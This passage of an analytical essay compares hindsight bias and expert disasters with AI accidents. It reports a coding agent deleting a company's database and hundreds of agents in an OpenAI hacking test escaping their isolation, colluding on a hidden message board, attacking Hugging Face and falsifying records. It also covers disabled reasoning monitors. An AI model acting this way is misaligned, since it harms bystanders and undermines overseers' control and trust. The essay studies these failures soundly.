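Fischhoff repeated this with other students and three other events. Naming an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. It also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won put great weight on a remark that British officers had learned caution from early defeats, much more than students who thought the Gurkhas had won did.

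Some of this could be reasonable, because a student who isn't sure how much mountain fighting favors the Gurkhas learns something from hearing that they won. Fischhoff therefore asked another group to guess the answers of students who had not been told the outcome, since the outcome had no effect on those answers. Knowing the outcome still raised the guesses by 8.7 points. Telling people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome hardly helped.

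Later studies suggest that the bias is real but usually modest. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues combined 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (2004) and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. This means a typical person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65 percent of the people who don't. The effect was smaller for real events and case histories than for trivia questions. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found a similar average across 122 studies in *The hindsight bias* (1991), and calculated that the bias would change the decisions of at most 7 to 27 percent of people, depending on the task.

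Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiment have had mixed results. A database of replications, in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60. In one failure, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, although pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The database describes the other failure in almost the same words, so it may be the same data. Hindsight effects of this size could easily decide a close case, though they probably can't make a wild accusation convincing.

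### From hindsight to blame

In a negligence case, an American court may compare the cost of a precaution with the damage it would have prevented, multiplied by how probable that damage looked beforehand. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski tested whether people can make this comparison after an accident. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording about a city with a new drawbridge. For $100,000 a year, the city could employ an operator in winter to raise the bridge if ice and debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring only if the chance of a flood was above 10 percent a year.

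Among students who heard the evidence as a planning hearing, 24 percent voted to hire the operator. Others heard nearly identical evidence as a trial, after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. In this group, 57 percent found the city negligent for a choice that three-quarters of the planning group had also made. In one version of the trial, the judge warned jurors about hindsight and asked them to imagine other ways events could have gone, but 56 percent still found the city negligent. The exact gap between the hearing and the trial is uncertain because the planning group had only 25 students and a trial may put people in a mood to assign blame.

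Legal training doesn't remove hindsight bias, according to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*. Bernstein (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight*, gives the example of an Italian court that in 2012 sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for manslaughter because they had not warned the public before an earthquake killed about 300 people. The example is imperfect, because prosecutors objected mainly that the group had reassured residents, not that it had failed to predict the earthquake. An appeals court cleared the scientists in 2014.

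### The same decision with a different ending

Outcome bias can occur even when everyone agrees on the odds. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His doctor went ahead with the operation. Even if the figure of 70 applies only to survivors, he could expect to live another 13.8 years on average with the operation (0.92 × 15) and 10 without it.

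Twenty students rated this and similar decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The doctor's decision averaged 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was a success. That difference probably understates the bias, because each student saw both versions and many remembered their earlier answers.

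Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. The effect was much larger, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. It was still 0.64 standard deviations among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

Specialists show the same bias in their own field. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave 112 practicing anesthesiologists 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one reduced the share of "appropriate care" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. Official inquiries into disasters rely on similar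 experts to review far worse injuries.

It would be a mistake to ignore outcomes altogether. Suppose that half of all engineering teams are careless, and that careless teams fail 10 percent of the time and careful ones 1 percent:

- chance that a team is careless, given that it failed: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.005) ≈ 91%
- chance that a team is careless, given that it succeeded: 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.495) ≈ 48%

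If we know nothing else about a team, a failure is strong evidence of carelessness, but a success is evidence of almost nothing. The law article *Hindsight Evidence* discusses a similar question about police shootings in which the officer says the victim seemed to be reaching for a weapon. Most courts won't let the jury hear that the police found no weapon. Some judges have reasonably objected, because an unarmed person is less likely to have moved as if drawing one. But an outcome is useful mainly as a substitute for missing facts. An investigator who has the team's test results and emails should learn little more from the failure itself.

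### Foolish experts and obvious warnings

Both biases make the experts in a disaster look less competent than they were. This is unfair to the experts. The first international report on Chernobyl, for example, blamed the operators partly for breaking rules that did not exist. It also makes the disaster harder to learn from, because an engineer who thinks that only a fool would have launched Challenger has no reason to look for the same reasoning in his own reviews. The biases also make these cases seem irrelevant to the argument about AI, because everyone already accepts that incompetent people cause accidents.

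Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were, so we overestimate how much the experts knew. In *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff traces his interest in the subject to Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Critics blamed the naval commander for missing signals buried in noise. Wohlstetter argued that a signal is always clear after the event because we know what it was a signal of.

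Noise makes a real warning hard to identify in advance. Suppose that one of the 2,000 or so safety reports American nuclear plants file in a year is a real warning of a meltdown, and that a good reviewer recognizes a real warning 90 percent of the time and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other reports. The reviewer would flag about 100 reports, each with a less than 1 percent chance of being the real warning, whereas a historian who starts from the accident reads only the real one.

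This doesn't excuse everyone who ignored a warning, because some warnings take little effort to act on. Babcock & Wilcox's one-page notice would have been worth sending even if the warning had only a 1 in 100 chance of being right. Stopping all sales of gasoline or all lending to home buyers would require a higher chance than that.

Evidence from before the disaster offers some protection against hindsight bias. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, ran ten experiments with 2,043 people. In one scenario, a farmer spends her flood-protection budget on her workers' kitchens. Readers who learned that a flood had then killed three people thought the flood had been more likely, and the farmer more negligent, than readers who learned that the river had stayed low. The best remedy they tried was having an expert state what the probability had been beforehand.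 Warning people about the bias makes no noticeable difference, according to Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025).

By this test, the case against Boeing is strong, because its own pilot called the slow response in the simulator "catastrophic" six years before the first crash. The case against the Soviet designers is also strong, because in 1983 their colleagues described the control-rod effect as extremely dangerous. Froggatt's warning about cane toads is weaker evidence, because he was one critic arguing from an analogy. Even a document written before the disaster is flawed evidence, because somebody picked it out of thousands of others after learning what to look for.

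### Near misses

If people judge decisions by their results, they are also likely to be too lenient about bad decisions that turn out well by luck. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Their participants, who included NASA staff, evaluated a fictional manager who had launched an unmanned spacecraft after skipping a review and failing to investigate a possible design flaw. In one version, the mission went smoothly. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right position. In the third, the sun was in the wrong position and the spacecraft was lost.

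Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the smooth mission, and much lower after the loss, even though the manager had made the same decisions each time and the lucky escape had shown that the flaw was real. In later work on hurricanes, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who had escaped damage by chance were less inclined to protect themselves the next time, unless something reminded them how close the damage had come.

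A near miss does contain some good news, which is part of why it misleads. It shows that the fault doesn't always lead to disaster, but also that the fault happens. Suppose an engineer believes that a seal will be damaged on 1 flight in 1,000, and that half of such flights will end in disaster, for a total risk of 1 in 2,000. Then seals are damaged on 7 of the first 24 flights, as on the shuttle, with no disaster. If the engineer starts with no idea how dangerous damage is, a standard formula for updating on seven harmless cases gives a chance of disaster of 1 in 9 for the next one:

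- new risk per flight: 7/24 × 1/9 ≈ 0.03, or about 1 in 31

Damage now looks less deadly than the engineer thought, but flying looks about 65 times as dangerous, so someone who notices only the first change will be falsely reassured.

Near misses are valuable when an organization counts them as failures. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA runs, usually without being penalized, and the reports reveal problems that would otherwise be discovered only after a crash.

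### What a list of disasters leaves out

A list of disasters hides how often experts fail, and it can't show on its own that a suspected cause contributed to them. Suppose nine out of ten disasters followed pressure to meet a deadline. If nine out of ten successful projects were also under such pressure, it doesn't explain why some projects failed and others succeeded. The Apollo program had a famous deadline and landed on the moon six times, though three astronauts died in a fire before the first landing.

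A base rate requires a denominator, the number of times something could have gone wrong. Several fields have one.

Aviation has the best record. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reis Heyer calculated in 2024 that a passenger boarding a commercial flight between 1968 and 1977 had a 1 in 350,000 chance of being killed. Between 2018 and 2022 the chance was 1 in 13.7 million, about 39 times lower, even though that period includes both 737 MAX crashes. The industry that produced the MAX could hardly have made flying that much safer without a great deal of expertise.

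*Approved drugs* fail more often, but usually in smaller ways. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, for a median of nearly 12 years. Safety problems led to a withdrawal, a boxed warning or a public safety notice for 71 of them, or 32 percent, but only three were withdrawn. The sample excludes Vioxx, which was approved in 1999. A new warning can mean that the monitoring system worked, so 32 percent is not the rate at which regulators made bad decisions. Drugs have also continued to cause birth defects despite the reforms that followed thalidomide. French health agencies estimated in 2017 that valproate, an epilepsy drug, had caused major malformations in 2,150 to 4,100 children in France alone.

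Biological control looks much safer than the cane toad suggests, at least for weeds. A 2014 review by Max Suckling and René Sforza covered 512 species released against weeds and found no known serious harm to other plants from more than 99 percent of them. The cactus moth was one of the exceptions. Most of the species were insects that specialists had tested for a narrow diet, but nobody tested the cane toad this way. Some harm may have gone unnoticed where few people looked, although the loss of a whole plant population would be hard to miss. When biological control disappoints, it is mostly because it doesn't work. By a 2016 count, only about 10 percent of some 6,000 releases of insects against insect pests controlled the pest satisfactorily.

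Nuclear power allows a comparison of predicted and actual accident rates. Safety studies of existing American reactors have typically put the chance of serious core damage at around 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and the regulator's goal is 1 in 10,000. The world's power reactors have together run for roughly 20,000 years. In that time, three major accidents have destroyed or badly damaged five cores: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima in Japan, where a tsunami knocked out the cooling in 2011.

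| Predicted risk per reactor-year | Core-damage events expected | Chance of at least 3 | Chance of at least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32% | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 8% | 0.4% |

The predictions look badly wrong when five cores are counted, but that column treats the events as independent, and a single tsunami caused three of them. If we count three accidents instead, the record is a little worse than predicted, which could be bad luck. Including smaller fuel melts, such as the one at the Fermi reactor, would make it look worse. The comparison also combines very different designs, including the RBMK, which no American study ever described. The shared cause at Fukushima is the more useful finding, because many safety studies had considered only faults that start inside the plant.

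Expertise has clearly lowered the rate of disaster in aviation, and host testing has very probably done so in biological control. Drug regulation almost certainly has too, though nobody knows how many harmful drugs companies abandoned because they expected the drugs to fail the tests. Nuclear power has had too few accidents to measure a trend with confidence.

A field can gain a great deal of technical skill without having fewer disasters, as finance did. Economists at the International Monetary Fund counted 151 systemic banking crises between 1970 and 2017, while the two previous decades had very few. Those decades had strict controls on banks and on money crossing borders, so the increase doesn't show that better models caused harm.

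Nobody can calculate how often chemicals cause slow harms like those of lead and CFCs, because the number of harmless chemicals is unknown. Industry uses tens of thousands of chemicals, and most are not known to have done harm on the scale of leaded gasoline. But some of them may have harms that haven't been found because no one has studied them as closely as Clair Patterson studied lead.

### Technology as a series of bets

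A base rate of harm also has to be compared with the rate for the alternatives. Nuclear power has killed about 0.03 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima, according to the website Our World in Data, while coal kills about 25, mostly through air pollution. People who blocked reactors and got coal plants instead probably caused far more deaths than they prevented. Optimists about AI often cite this as a reason not to let fear of accidents stop a new technology.

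The blogger Scott Alexander answered them in 2023. He agreed that technology has been an excellent bet, and that a world that invents fuels, refrigerants and medicines is much better off than one that never tries, even counting the disasters. But he argued that building a technology that could destroy civilization means staking everything on one bet, which a sensible gambler never does, however good the odds.

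The gambling rule comes from the physicist John Kelly. Suppose a coin lands heads 75 percent of the time and each bet on heads pays even money. A gambler who stakes a fraction *f* of his money every round has a long-run growth rate of:

- 0.75 × ln(1 + *f*) + 0.25 × ln(1 − *f*)

This is highest when *f* is one half, which makes the money grow by about 14 percent a round. Staking everything each round gives a higher average result, about 58 times the original stake after ten rounds. But that average comes entirely from the 5.6 percent of gamblers who win all ten rounds, and the rest have nothing.

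The first half of Alexander's reply fits the base rates well, although the examples need careful interpretation. Without leaded gasoline, people would still have had cars, running on gasoline with some other remedy for engine knock. Experts can therefore make a terrible choice in developing a technology that is worth having.

The second half is open to several objections. Kelly's rule maximizes long-run growth, but someone who valued every extra dollar equally would prefer the higher average. Research also comes in steps, so a society can stake a little, see what happens and then stake more. This works where a small trial would reveal the danger of a large one, as it would have with the sparrow campaign. It would not have worked for CFCs, which looked just as safe after ten years of sales as after one. Refusing a technology can also be a gamble, if it would have protected people from something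 worse. And almost anything new has some tiny chance of ending the world, so "never" can't be meant literally.

Most of the argument survives without Kelly's rule. Suppose that the whole future is worth 100, that a new technology has a 5 percent chance of destroying it, and that a few years of further work would cut the chance to 2 percent at a cost of 1:

- go ahead now: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- wait: 0.98 × (100 − 1) ≈ 97

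Waiting gives the better result on a plain average, though it would not be worthwhile if the initial danger were one in a million. The dispute is therefore about how large the risk of total loss is and how much a delay would reduce it. Base rates from planes, drugs and reactors can't establish the size of that risk, because people survived every disaster in those records and could count the dead and change the design.

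## Accidents and organizational drift in AI so far

AI has no accident record comparable to that of aviation or nuclear power, and no AI accident has yet done damage on the scale of thalidomide or Chernobyl. But there is some evidence about how AI models fail and how the companies that build them respond to warnings. The two are worth considering separately, because whether a model's failure is contained or grows into a large accident can depend on how careful the company is.

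### Consistent and inconsistent errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) examines whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. The title refers to a theory from Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a co-author, that people are a "hot mess" of inconsistent behavior despite their intelligence, and that very intelligent machines may be too.

The researchers gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts:

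- error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter. A model that picks the same wrong option every time has only bias. The team's main measure, *error-incoherence*, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

- error-incoherence = variance / error

A score of 0 means that the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 means that its mistakes follow no pattern.

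In the summer of 2025 the team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. The team also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function.

On every task, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even among attempts at the same question, longer ones were about as accurate as shorter ones but more scattered. The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and, if anything, less consistent ones on the hardest. In the imitation task, larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.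 Averaging several answers reduced variance, but an agent can't average several attempts at an irreversible action.

Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about goals that developers train into a model by mistake, and think these goals deserve relatively more attention.

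### Why the measure does not support the forecast

The score behaves oddly when a model is usually right. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, show that on the multiple-choice tests used to compare model sizes it comes to roughly this:

- answers that differ from the model's most common answer / answers that are wrong

If the most common answer is correct, every wrong answer differs from it, so the score is 1 however rarely the model makes a mistake. A model that is right eight times out of nine scores 1, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125.

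Suppose that two models answer ten questions ten times each. The small model always gives the same wrong answer to five questions, and gets the other five right seven times out of ten. The large model gets every question right nine times out of ten:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 65 | 10 |
| Answers that differ from the most common one | 15 | 10 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.23 | 1 |

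The large model is better and changes its answer less often, but it gets a far higher incoherence score. Graham and colleagues also re-measured three model families on hard questions using four other metrics, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On all four, the largest model in each family was more consistent than the smallest.

Hägele and colleagues could fairly reply that they set out to measure what errors look like, not how often they happen, and that a model that is usually right does make scattered errors. But that makes their result for larger models much less surprising.

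The finding about longer reasoning is more robust, though its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that for many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long one can do so for several. The extra scatter in answers would then come from the questions rather than the models.

The biggest difficulty is that the tests could hardly have revealed a model with a goal of its own. Most of them had a known right answer, and a model with a harmful aim would usually have no reason to get a chemistry question wrong. Hägele and colleagues believe that none of their tasks involved a badly specified training goal, and they expect errors from such a goal to dominate where one exists. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts the finding of high variance but rejects the advice to plan mainly for accidents.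 She argues that a model can also drift steadily away from reality while its answers stay consistent, and that the measure can't detect this.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

Something close to the predicted industrial accident happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder, Jeremy Crane, reported that a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had deleted the company's live database. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, the agent ran into mismatched credentials and responded by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token that had broader permissions than the company realized. The backups were deleted too, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. The company eventually recovered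 the data. The Verge advises caution about the details because part of the story comes from the chatbot's own explanation of what it did.

The agent should have asked before deleting anything. But Crane blamed the systems around it more than the agent itself, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The hosting company, Railway, let a single command erase a volume without confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the data. These are ordinary engineering mistakes, and a careless employee with the same token could have done the same damage. The case doesn't show how often agents do such things, because nobody has counted the tasks they finished without incident.

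### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve some data as proof. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but they found ways to communicate, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

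METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already worked out how to produce the proof without solving the tasks, but believed that an automated grader would also check how they had obtained it. METR concluded that they carried out the attack mainly to learn how the grader worked, rather than to steal answers.

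They were wrong about the grader. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), by OpenAI, OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the break-in could not have raised any score. Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

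Many agents noted in their reasoning that attacking another company was outside their task or unethical, so their mistake about the grader does not explain their willingness to do it. A few refused and left. One agent stopped because it thought the attack was unauthorized, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90 percent of them quickly joined in. In a person, this behavior would count as a motivation failure, and it fits the description of a reckless AI well.

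In this incident, hundreds of agents pursued the same unwanted aim for days, although they sometimes got in each other's way. That is closer to the failure Hägele and colleagues said deserved more attention, in which training rewards the wrong thing, than to an AI distracted by poetry. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training had reinforced them.

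METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had to rely on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified. The cases METR found were small tests, but METR can't rule out others that were better hidden.

### What OpenAI's staff noticed

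The agents' behavior was a failure of the models. OpenAI's response to the earlier signs of it was a failure of the organization. OpenAI's technical report gives enough detail to set the two side by side:

| Date in 2026 | Agents | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|
| May | Leave messages for one another and reach the internet | One team notices both |
| June 27 | Scan the research network | Trace an alert to the hacking test and advise that it need not stop |
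| July 4–7 | Overload a shared service until it fails | Find that agents had taken control of the service, repair it and resume testing |
| July 8–13 | Start a new message board and break into Hugging Face | – |
| July 19–21 | Gain control of some of OpenAI's own research computers | Discover the break-in and disclose it |

The leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered, although other employees had seen it weeks earlier. This communication failure resembles the one at Babcock & Wilcox before Three Mile Island. The June 27 decision was different because the responders knew agents were using the service as a message board and let the test continue. They may have thought the trouble was confined to a test environment. It is unclear from the reports whether the wish to finish the test also influenced them.

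OpenAI also had software that monitored its models' reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. The company says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, since OpenAI made the comparison after learning what to look for. Even so, the company could have recognized beforehand that it was risky to leave the monitors off during a test of hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards deliberately removed.

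### The case for drift in AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies already show all four of the mechanisms they found behind Challenger and the 737 MAX. Their evidence is:

- *Production pressure*: a few companies are racing one another, and governments treat the race between the United States and China as a matter of national security. Anyone who wants to delay a release has to justify the delay.
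- *False assurance from past success*: developers treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence that the next, more capable model will be safe.
- *Structural secrecy*: safety researchers and product teams work apart, and several researchers have resigned in public, saying that their companies put products first.
- *Erosion of independent oversight*: companies write their own safety policies, run the tests and decide whether they have passed.

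The evidence about oversight is strong, but "erosion" is the wrong word for what it describes. The FAA once checked more of Boeing's work itself, whereas AI companies never had a comparable regulator. The other evidence mostly shows conditions in which drift could happen, while NASA's flight reviews recorded actual drift, as reviewers accepted more and more damage to the same seals.

Barkett and colleagues concede much of this. They write that they have no "smoking gun" and that the resignations and revised safety policies could equally come from organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. They also grant that AI companies are far more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were. They propose testing whether changes to companies' safety policies follow new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or moves by competitors, which would suggest drift. Nobody has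 yet published the results of such a test.

OpenAI's handling of the message board fits part of the theory. Staff saw an anomaly, judged it tolerable and saw it return in a worse form. But this took only about two months, and OpenAI repaired the service when it found that agents had taken it over. Poor communication explains more of what happened than a slow change in standards does.

### Measures that point the other way

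AI companies have also slowed their own work for the sake of safety. In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its work on its Astra model and held back its largest planned training run. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the Astra pause as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability. OpenAI's new rules reverse the burden of proof that applied on June 27 by requiring staff who receive the most serious kind of alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

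After a short delay, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's own safety policy. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company significantly strengthened its protections before the release. Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

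The second decision, to shelve GPT-6.1, is better evidence against drift. OpenAI made it based on tests alone, before the model had harmed anyone outside the company, whereas NASA waived its restriction on shuttle launches six times in a row before the Challenger accident. Caution after an accident is weak evidence about an organization's habits. NASA also stopped flying after Challenger and made reforms, yet it lost Columbia seventeen years later in much the same way.

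Outside scrutiny has also grown. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can ask for narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. OpenAI made agreements with four outside groups the next month. METR took no payment for its July investigation, apart from free use of OpenAI's models to do the work, whereas Boeing paid the employees who checked its designs for the FAA.

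Outside evaluators still work at a company's invitation, however. OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation and could remove any information that wasn't already public. METR says that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its choices in drafting the report, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. One reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called for the kind of access that US crash investigators have, by law if necessary. METR also wants inquiries into the root causes of such incidents, including the training that produced the behavior. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these could take weeks or months.

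### Normal accidents among AI agents

In 2023, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy applied Perrow's theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*. They argued that AI systems were already complex and would become tightly coupled as different algorithms began to interact directly, so a normal accident would eventually happen. That conclusion has the same weakness as Perrow's description of such accidents as "inevitable", but their prediction about coupling has held up well. Companies now connect agents to their code, their cloud accounts and one another, and OpenAI's tests in July launched tens of thousands of agents.

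OpenAI had given the agents in those tests a shared service for installing software, and they used it to reach one another and the internet in a way nobody had planned. This is what Perrow called interactive complexity. The system was also tightly coupled. Once one agent had found a way into Hugging Face's systems and another had confirmed it, hundreds switched to the attack within hours. The incident at PocketOS took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to step in. Perrow would probably not have called either case a true system accident, because people had made avoidable mistakes in both.

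He also assumes that faults combine by chance, whereas agents can search for combinations that work. An engineer working full time and trying one combination an hour would need about 81 years to try every combination of three parts in a system of 100. If 1,200 agents each worked at that rate around the clock and never repeated one another's work, they would finish in less than six days. Real agents duplicate a great deal of work, but a weakness that would almost never cause trouble by accident is much more dangerous when many agents are searching for it.

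Large numbers of agents don't provide many independent checks, either. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that bad behavior spreads faster among agents that are too closely connected and too similar. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on only two models, which may help explain why so few refused. *EAIR* (2026), which examines groups of agents working inside businesses, cites a study in which agents colluded, conformed and deferred to authority fairly often, and safeguards on each agent did not prevent this.

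Perrow's remedy was to loosen the coupling, and OpenAI has begun to do this by isolating its test environments more strictly from one another and from the internet. Isolation is easier in a laboratory than in a business, where an agent is useful largely because of what it can access.

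## Which causes would remain in superhuman AI

The agents that broke into Hugging Face misjudged how OpenAI graded them, and many knew they were attacking a bystander. A superhuman AI would probably understand the grading correctly. It would leave the bystander alone only if it gave enough weight to the bystander's interests, which greater ability doesn't ensure. The human disasters also had both kinds of cause, mistaken judgment and too little concern for those harmed, though the two are harder to separate.

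### Missing facts and novelty

Midgley would have had to found a new branch of science to see the danger of CFCs in 1928. A superhuman AI could almost by definition do this, so it might close many such gaps in knowledge. It would also think of simple tests that the experts skipped, such as feeding a cane toad to a monitor lizard to see whether the toad would poison it.

Other gaps would stay open however clever the AI was. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that small uncertainties in a chaotic system grow exponentially. Weather simulations, for example, become useless after about ten days. Heninger (2023) works through the case of a pinball. Each time the ball hits a disk, the uncertainty in its position grows about fivefold, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks in 12 bounces. Better instruments hardly help:

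- extra bounces from measuring 1,000 times more precisely: ln 1,000 / ln 5 ≈ 4

Commenters on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* replied that professional players can keep a ball in play for days. They catch the ball on a flipper and send it up the same safe ramp again, so they never need to know where it would be after 12 bounces. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* added that a capable planner would choose plans that don't require it to predict unpredictable events.

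This seems right about winning at pinball but less reassuring about side effects. A player can control the ball because he is watching it. Midgley controlled engine knock very well, but he had no control over children's blood lead, which he wasn't measuring.

Novelty is another difficulty, because the most capable agents build the newest things. Even an AI that thinks very fast can't collect thirty years of data on human exposure in a week, so it would need to simulate the body well enough to replace the data. Otherwise, it could wait or release a product in one region first. Whether it does so depends partly on how much it cares about the harm, as well as on what it knows.

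### Model error

A superhuman AI would surely have found the programming bug at Moody's, and probably the lithium-7 reaction that Castle Bravo's designers missed. Calculation mistakes should become rare. A wrong theory is harder to catch because the checks are often based on the same theory.

Suppose the AI calculates that the risk of a catastrophe is 1 in a billion. Suppose also that it has cut the chance of a serious flaw in its reasoning from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, and that a flaw still brings a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Flaws then contribute a risk of 1 in 100 million, ten times the calculated risk. The AI could learn how far to trust its predictions by comparing them with outcomes, as weather forecasters have, but catastrophes are too rare for it to practice on them.

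### One mind or many copies

Superhuman AI seems more likely to remove split knowledge than any other cause. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could gather what people on the spot know, much of which they can't put into words. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues in response that powerful AI can turn such know-how into data that a company can copy, and can process far more of it than any manager.

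In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company run by copies of one model, which merge what they learn and almost never misunderstand one another. He gives this picture a 25 percent chance of being roughly right. Different people at Boeing knew different parts of the danger from MCAS. A single mind that knew every part could not have approved the plane without knowing the danger.

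But people outside the company would still know less than the AIs running it. Patel expects a wider gap between these AIs, which would know everything, and the shareholders, who would know roughly nothing. The gap in knowledge at Chernobyl was between designers and operators, whereas in an automated company it would be between the AI and whoever is supposed to supervise it.

Merging also removes a safeguard, because copies of one mind don't catch one another's mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested this with groups of ten agents that forecast the answers to questions. When all ten ran on the same model, their errors had a correlation of about 0.68. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent forecasters they were worth:

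- 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

The ten agents together were right 67.6 percent of the time, and one agent working alone was right 70.2 percent of the time.

Using models from several companies reduces shared errors less than one would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations overstate the models' shared blind spots because the paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an outcome that nobody could have predicted shifts every model's error in the same direction. For example, two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no misconceptions.

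*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) is better evidence, because it corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It still finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern in three datasets. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers may overstate how diverse a group of models is. Nobody knows whether the trend continues up to superhuman ability, where models would make fewer mistakes and the remaining ones would be those that no available checker could detect.

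### Proxies

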